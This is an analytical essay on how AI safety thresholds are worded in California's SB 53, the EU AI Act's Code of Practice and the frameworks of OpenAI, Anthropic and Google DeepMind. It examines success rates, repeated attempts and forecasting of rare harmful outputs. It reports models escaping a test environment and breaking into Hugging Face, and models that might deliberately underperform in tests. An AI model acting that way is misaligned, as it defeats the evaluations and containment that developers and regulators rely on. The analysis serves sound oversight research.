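The definition describes a risk rather than an ability, so a model's success rate matters only if it affects the probability of harm. This is an advantage in principle, for the same reason that expected harm is a good basis for Google DeepMind's thresholds. In practice, a developer's framework must describe how it sets thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". An assessor must then decide whether an ability *could* create a *material* risk that the model will *materially* contribute to the harm, and the act defines none of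 these three words.

### How likely is a "material" risk?

Suppose that people attempt $A$ attacks a year with a model's help, that each succeeds with probability $p$, and that every success does enough harm to meet the definition. If a "material" risk is a yearly chance of at least $r$ that one of these attacks succeeds, the model reaches it when

$$p = 1-(1-r)^{1/A}.$$

| If "material" means a yearly chance of | Success rate needed with 10 attempts a year | Success rate needed with 1,000 attempts a year |
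|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 0.07% |

The highest and lowest success rates in the table differ by a factor of more than 6,000, and the act doesn't clearly rule out any of them. The bottom row seems the least plausible, since few people would call a one-in-three chance of mass death immaterial. It is closer to the standard in the bill that became New York's RAISE Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum, that standard was narrower than California's and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. In ordinary English, "probable" means more likely than not.

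The definition also doesn't specify a time period. A 1% chance per year becomes a 9.6% chance over ten years, so the answer could depend on whether an assessor considers one year or the whole time people use the model.

"Materially contribute" raises a different problem, because it doesn't clearly require uplift. Suppose five of every 100 attacks would succeed without the model and six would with it. If all 100 attackers rely heavily on the model, it arguably contributes to all six successes, although it adds only one. On this reading, a model could pose a catastrophic risk without raising anyone's success rate.

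An exception brings back part of the comparison by excluding any risk that comes from information publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). Like OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, this limit prevents a developer from excusing its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot. But the exception covers only information, so it doesn't clearly apply to troubleshooting a failed experiment, which may help a novice more than any text.

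### "Expert-level assistance" without "meaningful" oversight

"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for novices concern what the person can do with it. A novice with excellent advice may still fail at the lab work, as most participants in the trial did.

The expert level can also be low. On Anthropic's virology questions with images, a model could match the human experts while getting more than three out of four wrong. The wording also seems to exclude help that falls short of expert level, however many people receive it. If competent but less than expert help raised the success rate of 10,000 people from zero to 0.1%, about ten of them would succeed. A court might treat any help good enough to produce ten weapons as expert-level, but then "expert-level" would add nothing to the rest of the statute's sentence.

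For cyberattacks, the act requires that the model operate with no "meaningful" human oversight. This is looser than OpenAI's "without human intervention", because an attack can include a trivial intervention and still meet the definition. It also makes autonomy depend on the success rate, because a model that often fails needs a person to keep correcting it, and at some point those corrections become meaningful oversight. Two attacks could therefore do the same damage, but only the one by the more reliable model would meet this part of the definition.

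An earlier US executive order also used words of degree. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, covered models with "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first phrase is closer to a success rate than the wording of SB 53, since testers can score performance, but the order didn't specify how high the level had to be. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European code uses similar wording, covering "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and OpenAI repeats that phrase in its governance document.

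### The European Union's relative definition

The EU's AI Act defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Article 3*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the definitions. Again, the definition gives no number for that probability.

The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the definition that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, such a risk is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models.

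This definition doesn't require a judgment about how much success is dangerous, because it compares models only with each other. But the result still depends on how many attempts testers allow per task, which the definition doesn't specify. Suppose the most advanced model always solves 60% of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest, while a new model has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, the new model scores about 30%, half the leading model's score. If it gets ten attempts and needs only one success, it scores about 97%, while the leading model stays at 60%.

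A relative definition can also stop covering a model that is still dangerous. If the best models' success rate at some attack rises from 60% to 95%, a model that stays at 60% may no longer match them, although it would help an attacker as much as before.

Regulators can often avoid these questions by using training compute as the threshold. Article 51 (text at ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's figure. A developer can estimate this number before anyone tests the model, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years, and suggested that the European Commission explore thresholds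 based on capabilities instead.

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* contains a proposal for measuring capabilities more directly. It would use principal components analysis to combine scores from a diverse set of benchmarks into a few underlying measures, which would depend less on any one test. However, the scores would still follow different scoring rules, so a pass@1 score and a pass@10 score would enter the same calculation with different meanings unless someone standardised them first.

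### What the code requires of tiers and tests

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Following the code is voluntary and is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office oversees these rules. The table below draws on *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

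| Subject | What developers who sign the code must do | Success rate, repeated runs or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Define tiers by capability that are "measurable", with at least one that the model has not reached | No number required |
| Risk estimates | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Words such as "unlikely" are enough |
| Acceptance | Explain which risks are acceptable, and add a safety margin | The margin must allow for uncertainty, but its size is up to the developer |
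| Elicitation | Match what the relevant misusers could draw out of the model | No number of attempts |
| Rigour | Make results as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting | Large samples, significance tests and repeated runs are examples, not requirements |
| Reporting | Give the AI Office all relevant results and explain the tasks, scoring and elicitation | The scoring rule is required, but the code doesn't explicitly mention error margins |

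The code's glossary doesn't define "measurable", the most important word here, and developers could read it in two ways. A tier might be measurable if its text names a quantity and a level, or if testers can gather evidence about it. OpenAI's cyber tiers have no figures, so they would not be measurable in the first sense but could be in the second. OpenAI's claim that the tiers incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics" comes almost word for word from the code.

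OpenAI's document has a clearer gap on manipulation. The code requires developers to define tiers for four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes three tiers for each of the first three but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release. The document is a public summary, so the full framework sent to the AI Office may contain more.

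A safety margin is hard to apply without a success rate. If a tier began at a 50% success rate, a developer could treat a model as over it at 30% to allow for weak elicitation. If the tier is defined only by what a model "can" do, the developer has no number to lower. OpenAI gives precautionary designation as an example of its margin, meaning that it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This helps only if staff already agree on what crossing the threshold would look like.

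The elicitation rule comes closest to requiring a number of attempts, since retrying is a form of elicitation. The code's security rules, written for a different purpose, mention attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Suppose a misuser had that budget and could check the result of each attempt. At €50 per attempt, they could make 20,000 attempts, and a success rate of 0.0035% would give them a 50% chance of at least one success.

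Developers test far less than that. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares company practice with this rule, mentions pass@5 results as an example of adapting the computing power used in a test. With five attempts, a model needs a 13% success rate per attempt for an even chance of passing. Running 20,000 attempts at every task would be impractical, but a developer could estimate the success rate from fewer attempts and calculate what a misuser with a larger budget would achieve, though the code doesn't require that calculation.

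The reporting rules are stronger. If the AI Office receives the scoring rule and all relevant results, it will at least know whether a score of 80% counts tasks solved on the first attempt or tasks solved at least once in five attempts. A developer must also supply at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test. Five samples are too few to check a success rate, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all five 59% of the time, but the AI Office can ask for more. The public receives only a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, so the AI Office may know a success rate that is never published.

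Uncertainty also matters for a provision that lets developers skip some of the work, including outside testing. To qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, a new model must, among other conditions, score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". If two equally capable models each had a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, their scores would differ by eight points or more about 29% of the time. A margin wide enough to allow for this would be hard to call negligible, and a narrower one would make the exemption depend partly on chance. The code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, which makes qualifying harder, but it doesn't specify how wide.

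### When a developer's own words become binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework, but doesn't set capability thresholds. The wording of a company's policy therefore becomes a standard for judging its conduct. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the civil penalty for failing to comply, which is up to \$1 million per violation.

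Suppose a framework promises stronger safeguards once a model "can" build a certain kind of exploit. In testing, the model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. The developer has broken its framework if "can" means that the model has succeeded once, or succeeds within ten attempts, but has complied if it means that the model usually or dependably succeeds. The Attorney General would have to prove that one of the first two meanings is correct. Under a rule like Anthropic's from 2023, the test logs would be enough to show whether the developer had complied.

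Leaving the success rate unstated also makes a developer's claims harder to challenge. The act prohibits materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, but it exempts claims that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If the threshold can reasonably be read in several ways, a developer can easily argue that it was reasonable to say its model had not reached it.

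The law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, because a company that publishes a number creates a standard it can clearly fail. This incentive is probably weak. The maximum penalty of \$1 million per violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which the duty begins, although one misjudged threshold might involve several violations. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum from \$10 million. A developer may also change the number later if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The damage to its reputation from missing a published number may matter more than the fine.

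The European code also relies on developers' own tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose how much risk is acceptable, but argues that setting the criteria in advance prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likewise values having companies decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable. Setting criteria in advance works only if their wording keeps the same meaning from one model to the next. A company could change the number of attempts in its tests, as Google DeepMind has done, without editing the tier. But the code requires developers to explain their scoring to the AI Office, so a regulator would have a chance to notice the change.

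OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. Its top cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so the word "can" is now part of a document that California law requires OpenAI to follow. But the Governance Framework makes deployment depend on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while the rule about halting development at Critical is in the Preparedness Framework.

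The two documents also cover different amounts of harm. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the governance document includes, for example, risks of more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion in damage. It leaves serious injuries out of that example, although SB 53 counts them. A model might often succeed at an attack that kills 60 people but almost never at one that kills thousands. Because the thresholds are nearly identical and neither document gives a success rate, it is unclear whether OpenAI expects both thresholds to trigger at the same point.

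Anthropic does not use the statutory definition of "catastrophic risk" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats, and deals with SB 53's numbers in "separate compliance frameworks". The separation is reasonable, because a policy for existential threats may need different thresholds from a law that starts at 51 casualties. But California may not be able to enforce the policy's wording, "significantly help" and "fully substitute", as a result. Anthropic's public statements about catastrophic risk could still fall under the rule against misleading claims, whichever document they appear in.

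A company's earlier decisions might be the best evidence of what its words mean. If a later model built exploit chains like Astra's and OpenAI placed it in a lower tier, the Attorney General could point to the earlier finding. OpenAI could answer that Astra's benchmark scores had also counted. That answer would be hard to refute, because OpenAI never explained how much weight it gave each result.

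### Would courts and regulators fill the gap?

Lawmakers often choose words like "material" and "reasonable" deliberately, because a fixed number can go out of date as models and defences change, and a developer can aim to stay just below it. An open standard covers cases that nobody foresaw, and guidance and court decisions gradually make it more precise. In American securities law, for example, companies have to disclose "material" facts, and courts decide whether a possible event is material by considering both how likely it is and how large it would be.

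Applying this method to SB 53 would supply much of what the definition lacks. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths would clearly be material, while a 1% chance of 51 serious injuries might not be. The success rate needed for a contribution to be material would fall as the possible harm grows, as the expected-harm formula implies. Developers also couldn't count on the reading most convenient for them, because California's legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the European code calls for "purposive interpretation" focused on assessing and reducing systemic risk.

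The weakness of this argument is that open standards become precise only if someone applies them in public, and there has been little time for that. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not begin enforcement until August 2, 2026.

The problem may not resolve itself in California. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and the penalties are small, so few cases are likely to reach a judgment. A court ruling on a company's framework would also be interpreting that company's own wording, which the company could then change. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must annually review the act's definitions of "frontier model" and the two kinds of developer, but this requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk".

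Incident reports won't help much either. The state will publish them only in anonymised, aggregated form, and the reporting duty mostly covers serious harm or a model that deceives its developer. A near miss such as the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify if nobody was hurt and the damage was limited.

Audits could have produced a better record. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. Auditors would have had to decide what "can" means in each protocol, perhaps dozens of times a year. The final act requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors and to report how much those assessors were involved.

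The threshold could still be clarified in California in two ways. Employees who assess catastrophic risks can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and a court might then have to consider what counts as a catastrophic risk. But an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so the court could decide the case without settling the definition. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If a standards body published a way to state success rates, a developer would have to explain how it approached that standard, even though the act itself specifies no rate.

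The argument for open standards is stronger in the EU, because the AI Office can act without waiting for a lawsuit. It receives the scoring rules, can request more samples, and could publish guidance on what makes a tier "measurable". The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission to provide such guidance on an ongoing basis and to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years. A two-year cycle is slow compared with AI development, but guidance on how to report a success rate would stay useful much longer than guidance on which rate is too high.

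## How a missing rate changes the verdict

Suppose testers run a model ten times on each of 20 cyber challenges, and it succeeds in 24 of the 200 runs. It succeeds six times on each of two challenges, twice on each of three and once on each of six, and it never succeeds on the other nine. The developer decided in advance that a model reaches the threshold if it solves at least half of the challenges, but didn't define "solves".

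| Meaning of "solves" | Score | At least half? |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at least once in ten runs | 11 of 20 (55%) | Yes |
| Succeeds at least once in five runs | 37% on average | Very rarely |
| Succeeds in a single run | 12% on average | No |
| Succeeds in most of the ten runs | 2 of 20 (10%) | No |
| Succeeds in every run | 0 of 20 | No |

The model crosses the threshold only under the most lenient rule, and that verdict depends on the number of runs. If the testers had made five of the ten runs, chosen at random, the model would have reached the cut-off about 6% of the time.

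### Applying the companies' wordings

The thresholds and scoring rules in the earlier cases lead to different verdicts on these results.

| Wording or rule | Verdict on the invented model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical: "can" build exploits for "many" systems | Open: it has succeeded on eleven challenges, usually succeeds on two and dependably on none |
| Google DeepMind: at least one success in a set number of attempts | 55% with 10 attempts; about 79% with 75, if the nine unsolved challenges have a 1% success rate |
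| Anthropic, 2023 appendix: one success in ten tries on half of the tasks | Over |
| Anthropic, 2023 main text: "50% aggregate success rate" | Under, at 12% |
| Anthropic, current: "fully substitute" | Under, because nine challenges remain unsolved |
| Meta: "consistently execute" | Under, because the model fails even its two best challenges 40% of the time |

The thresholds for helping novices also need a baseline. Suppose the 200 runs were attempts by novices using the model, and 3% would succeed without it. The model then multiplies their success rate by four, which is between Anthropic's two published cut-offs of 2.8 and 5, and raises it by nine percentage points. The words "meaningful" and "significantly" don't determine whether this increase is enough.

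California's definition of catastrophic risk could be much easier to meet. With ten attempts a year at a 12% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 72%. If each success did harm on the scale the act describes, that chance would be a "material" risk at any of the levels considered earlier.

### Choosing the reading after seeing the results

A developer that sees these scores before deciding how to read its threshold can defend either verdict without being dishonest. Staff who consider the model weak will treat the 12% average as its real ability, while staff who are worried will point to the eleven solved challenges. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that conflicts of interest can influence how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

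A public dispute of this kind followed the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cyber risk. But OpenAI said in the system card that these safeguards were necessary only if the cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded that the model lacked this ability. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53.

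OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the system card clarified what it had meant. The model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and OpenAI's experts agreed with that result. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found nothing ambiguous in the documents. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure this ability.

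A stated success rate wouldn't have settled whether both conditions must be met before the safeguards are required. It would have helped with the disagreement about autonomy, because the Midas Project could have compared the benchmark results with a rule such as "completes half of a set of day-long tasks". OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its interpretation, but it did so when it released the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have read the framework the same way if the tests had gone differently.

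### Scores that can't be compared

Suppose one company reports the invented model's score of 55%, and a competitor reports that its own model scores 30% on the same challenges with one run per challenge. The competitor's model succeeds two and a half times as often per run, but its lower score makes it look weaker.

A change in scoring had an even larger effect at Google DeepMind. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its AI-research test, with the model given one attempt. When Google later recalculated the result with several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic still allowed only one attempt on such tasks, so a reader comparing the three companies could easily have mistaken a difference in scoring for a difference in ability.

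Comparisons over time have the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments appeared to have weakened between versions without clear justification. Without change logs, outsiders can't easily judge whether a revision was legitimate, and even a careful log wouldn't normally show that the number of attempts had changed.

### Failures reported as inability

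The nine unsolved challenges are the easiest part of the invented results to misread, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. If the model had a 5% chance of solving each challenge on a given run, about five of the nine would probably show no success in ten runs. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts at each challenge would almost certainly solve most or all of the nine.

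*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When another project gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

AI Lab Watch describes what appears to be the same case and notes that the model wasn't dangerous. The developer had reached the right conclusion, but the low score didn't support that conclusion.

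Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show what a model can do but can never establish an upper limit on its abilities. That seems too strong for misuse, and they partly concede this. If testers are better than attackers at getting results out of a model, the testers' failures are informative. The argument is harder to answer for a model that might deliberately underperform in tests.

*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* makes a similar objection to Anthropic's conclusion that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours. It argues that Anthropic substantially under-elicited the model on at least one test. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic measured a score of 0.24 for this model and 0.21 for its predecessor on part of RE-Bench, but METR had already obtained 0.51 from the predecessor. Anthropic says its scores aren't directly comparable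 with METR's. That may be true, but a gap this large makes it hard to treat a low score as proof that the model can't do the tasks.

### Safeguards that come too late or too early

Requiring dependable success can delay safeguards for months. In Irregular's attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra, which OpenAI released eight weeks later. The odds of success rose almost fourfold, doubling about every four weeks. At that pace, the invented model's successors would go from a 12% success rate to 50% in under 12 weeks and to 90% in about 24 weeks. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, but they show how short the warning could be.

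If safeguards take six months to build, a developer that starts when the success rate is 12% would finish about when the model becomes dependable, while one that waits for 90% would finish six months after that. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that deciding early to protect Claude Opus 4 gave the company time to develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe this delay with a mathematical model. They place danger on a single scale and assume that testers report the highest level they detect. Since testers never detect more danger than exists, their estimate is on average too low. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity $k$, the chance of noticing that a model is a distance $x$ beyond a threshold is

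$$1-e^{-kx}.$$

For example, tests with a 50% chance of detecting a model one step beyond the threshold have a 75% chance at two steps. If a stricter definition of success halves their sensitivity, these chances fall to 29% and 50%. The calculation doesn't include false alarms, so by itself it makes the most lenient definition look best.

A rule that requires only one success can easily cause false alarms. Six of the eleven "solved" challenges in the invented results had just one success each. If the measured success rates were right, including zero for the nine unsolved challenges, a repeat of the whole test would reach the cut-off only about a quarter of the time.

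Scoring errors also accumulate over repeated runs. If the scoring software wrongly accepts 1% of failed runs, a model with no ability would be credited with solving about 10% of the challenges with ten runs at each, and 53% with 75 runs at each. None of the determinations described earlier clearly rested on such errors, but two of Gemini 3 Pro's eleven successes were shortcuts, so testers can't always trust a recorded success.

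### Critics and developers with the same results

OpenAI wrote that its model o3 was "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI never explained how it knew the model wasn't already past that point. OpenAI said o3's score was approaching the ceiling on one of the four tests. Its models matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three.

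OpenAI's position is defensible, because these tests covered knowledge and troubleshooting, and a model can outperform experts on questions without enabling a novice to finish the laboratory work. But the critic is right that the results didn't rule out o3 enabling a novice to do so. A reader also can't tell what score would have put o3 over the threshold.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have dangerous weapons capabilities because it did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the main bottlenecks. This wording implies that a model must succeed dependably to count as dangerous, so one that got novices past a bottleneck half the time could still count as safe. AI Lab Watch complains that Google gave results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance or explaining what results would change its conclusion. Google also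 did open-ended testing but didn't share the results, so its conclusion may have rested on better evidence than it published.

The most serious dispute concerned OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, then broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) quotes several experts, including Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project, who thought the models had probably met the threshold. The founder called this the "plain reading" because the models had tried different attacks over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits.

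OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the Critical threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The Midas Project's founder acknowledged that OpenAI might have a defence, because the threshold requires exploits of all severity levels and the attack might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system.

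If one success is enough, the break-in supports the critics under the attack condition, but it doesn't show that the models could exploit many hardened systems. A stated success rate would have narrowed this disagreement but not ended it, because the framework leaves other words undefined too. The verdict mattered immediately because a finding of Critical would have required a halt in development.

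### Does precautionary designation solve the problem?

Developers can avoid some of these disputes through precautionary designation, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. This reverses the burden of proof, so the developer has to show that a model is safe enough before leaving out the safeguards.

MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* praises Anthropic for acknowledging that no test is certain to reveal everything a model can do. But MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, argues that developers' frameworks fall short of the basic risk management practiced in mature industries.

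In practice, the reversed burden of proof sets the required success rate very low. If a 5% success rate would be dangerous, ruling it out with 95% confidence takes 59 runs with no successes, or 93 with one, and few tests of dangerous abilities include that many runs.

But testers can't calculate whether they have ruled something out unless they know which success rate they are trying to exclude. The 95% interval for the invented model's average success rate on these challenges is roughly 8% to 17%, which clearly rules out an average of 50% but not 10%. A precautionary approach therefore still requires a judgment about the success rate, which the developer usually doesn't publish.

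Anthropic based its doubt about Opus 4 largely on a comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to its report on the decision, Opus 4 performed so much better on important tests that the company could not rule out the need for stronger protections. That was a reasonable warning sign, but most new flagship models perform better than their predecessors, so the comparison can't show how much improvement is too much.

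It is also unclear how a precautionary designation ends. Anthropic wrote that it would continue testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model hadn't passed the threshold, but it didn't name a test result that would justify this conclusion. Since later models are usually more capable, a precautionary designation can easily become permanent. *GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that OpenAI treats the model as High in biology "like other recent models". Google DeepMind resolved its initial doubt about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think through further analysis, but it didn't publish a success rate.

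A permanent designation does little harm if the safeguards are cheap. Let $q$ be the probability that a model is really over the threshold, $M$ the cost of leaving such a model without safeguards, and $S$ the cost of applying safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Precaution is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{S}{S+M}.$$

If missing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, a 1% probability that the model is dangerous is enough to justify the safeguards. If unnecessary safeguards would be a quarter as bad as the missed danger, the probability has to be above 20%. A developer for which unnecessary safeguards would be a heavy burden therefore needs a better estimate of whether the model is over the threshold, and that estimate depends on what success rate the threshold requires.

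Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 were relatively easy to justify. The misuse filters covered a narrow set of weapons-related requests and required only moderate extra computing, although they could sometimes block legitimate questions. The security measures were more demanding, with over 100 controls, but they were useful preparation for later models anyway.

Precaution is much harder to apply to OpenAI's Critical threshold because crossing it means halting development. OpenAI's partial pause while it was unsure about Astra was a sensible compromise, since a complete halt on suspicion alone would have been very expensive. But the more expensive a halt is, the stronger a developer's incentive to demand proof before designating a model, so precaution is least reliable at the thresholds with the most serious consequences.

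A developer also doesn't have to apply precaution consistently. OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent as High in biology but not o3, an earlier model it had placed "on the cusp". The difference may have been justified, but OpenAI didn't publish a threshold for doubt that would explain it.

A precautionary designation can also leave it unclear whether other commitments apply. In a comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reader asks how a model that has reached a threshold differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had, and whether this distinction means the company technically kept an earlier promise. The protections are the same in both cases. But if another commitment applies only once a model has crossed the threshold, its status can remain unresolved for as long as Anthropic doesn't determine whether the model has crossed it.

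### Rare successes among a million attempts

A success rate that looks negligible in a test can matter once many people use a model. If users attempt a dangerous task a million times and the model succeeds once per 100,000 attempts on average, about ten attempts would be expected to succeed. A test with 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance of recording no successes, and ruling out a rate this high with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 runs without a success. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that events almost impossible to observe during testing can occur regularly after release.

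The million must be attempts at the dangerous task, not all the messages a model receives. If only one message in 10,000 is an attempt, a million messages contain 100 attempts, and the expected number of successes falls to 0.001. Ten successes also don't necessarily do ten times as much harm as one, because ten people might find the same software flaw or not recognise that they have succeeded.

The most sensible reading of "can" is success within a realistic number of attempts, but even then the verdict depends on the number of attackers. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, a single attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If 10,000 attackers each make 100 attempts, about ten will succeed. A threshold based on one typical attacker could therefore miss this danger.

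### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to estimate such rates without running millions of tests. Some requests are more likely than others to produce a harmful answer, so in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that probability for each request in a small sample, even when the model refuses nearly every time. They then extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in the sample to the most dangerous request in a much larger one.

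The extrapolation relies on a pattern in the highest probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that a request produces the harmful answer, and convert it to a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

$S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$. At high scores, $\log S(\psi)$ often falls almost linearly as $\psi$ rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. For example, they can use the growth in scores from the top 1% to the top 0.1% of requests to predict the scores of the top 0.001%.

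The researchers tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, because some were much further off. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

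Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even if no single request had a high probability of producing one.

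These results have two limits. The larger samples were at most about 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. The small and large samples also contained the same kinds of requests, but real attackers change their approach when one fails, so a forecast based on last month's requests may not apply to next month's.

A later test suggests that this second limit is serious. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and predicted the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

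Their explanation is that a small sample may miss a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred. Extending a line through the test's highest scores can't account for a kind of prompt that isn't in the sample.

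This may be why the two studies disagree. Jones and colleagues generated the requests for each substance from a single instruction, so the requests were probably more alike than real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum's test has limits too, since an offensive first word is a mild failure and the largest model had 32 billion parameters. Still, a forecast that underestimated the danger for every model shouldn't be the main reason for leaving out a safeguard.

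Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to fail more predictably. On the toxic prompts, their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They warn that such training could lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, so testers would need to check the model with measurements that the training didn't use.

OpenAI took a more direct approach in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It removed the old model's answers from recent conversations, had a new model answer instead, and counted undesired behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), that most safety tests provide limited evidence about how often such behaviour will occur after release.

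OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations and compared its estimates with the rates it later observed. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.5, although the worst errors were about ten times larger. For one model, OpenAI registered its predictions for 20 kinds of behaviour before release, so it couldn't adjust them afterwards. This is much stronger evidence than an untested forecast.

However, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If an attack succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, successful attacks would be far rarer than this limit, because only a small share of messages are attacks. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial testing for rare and severe risks.

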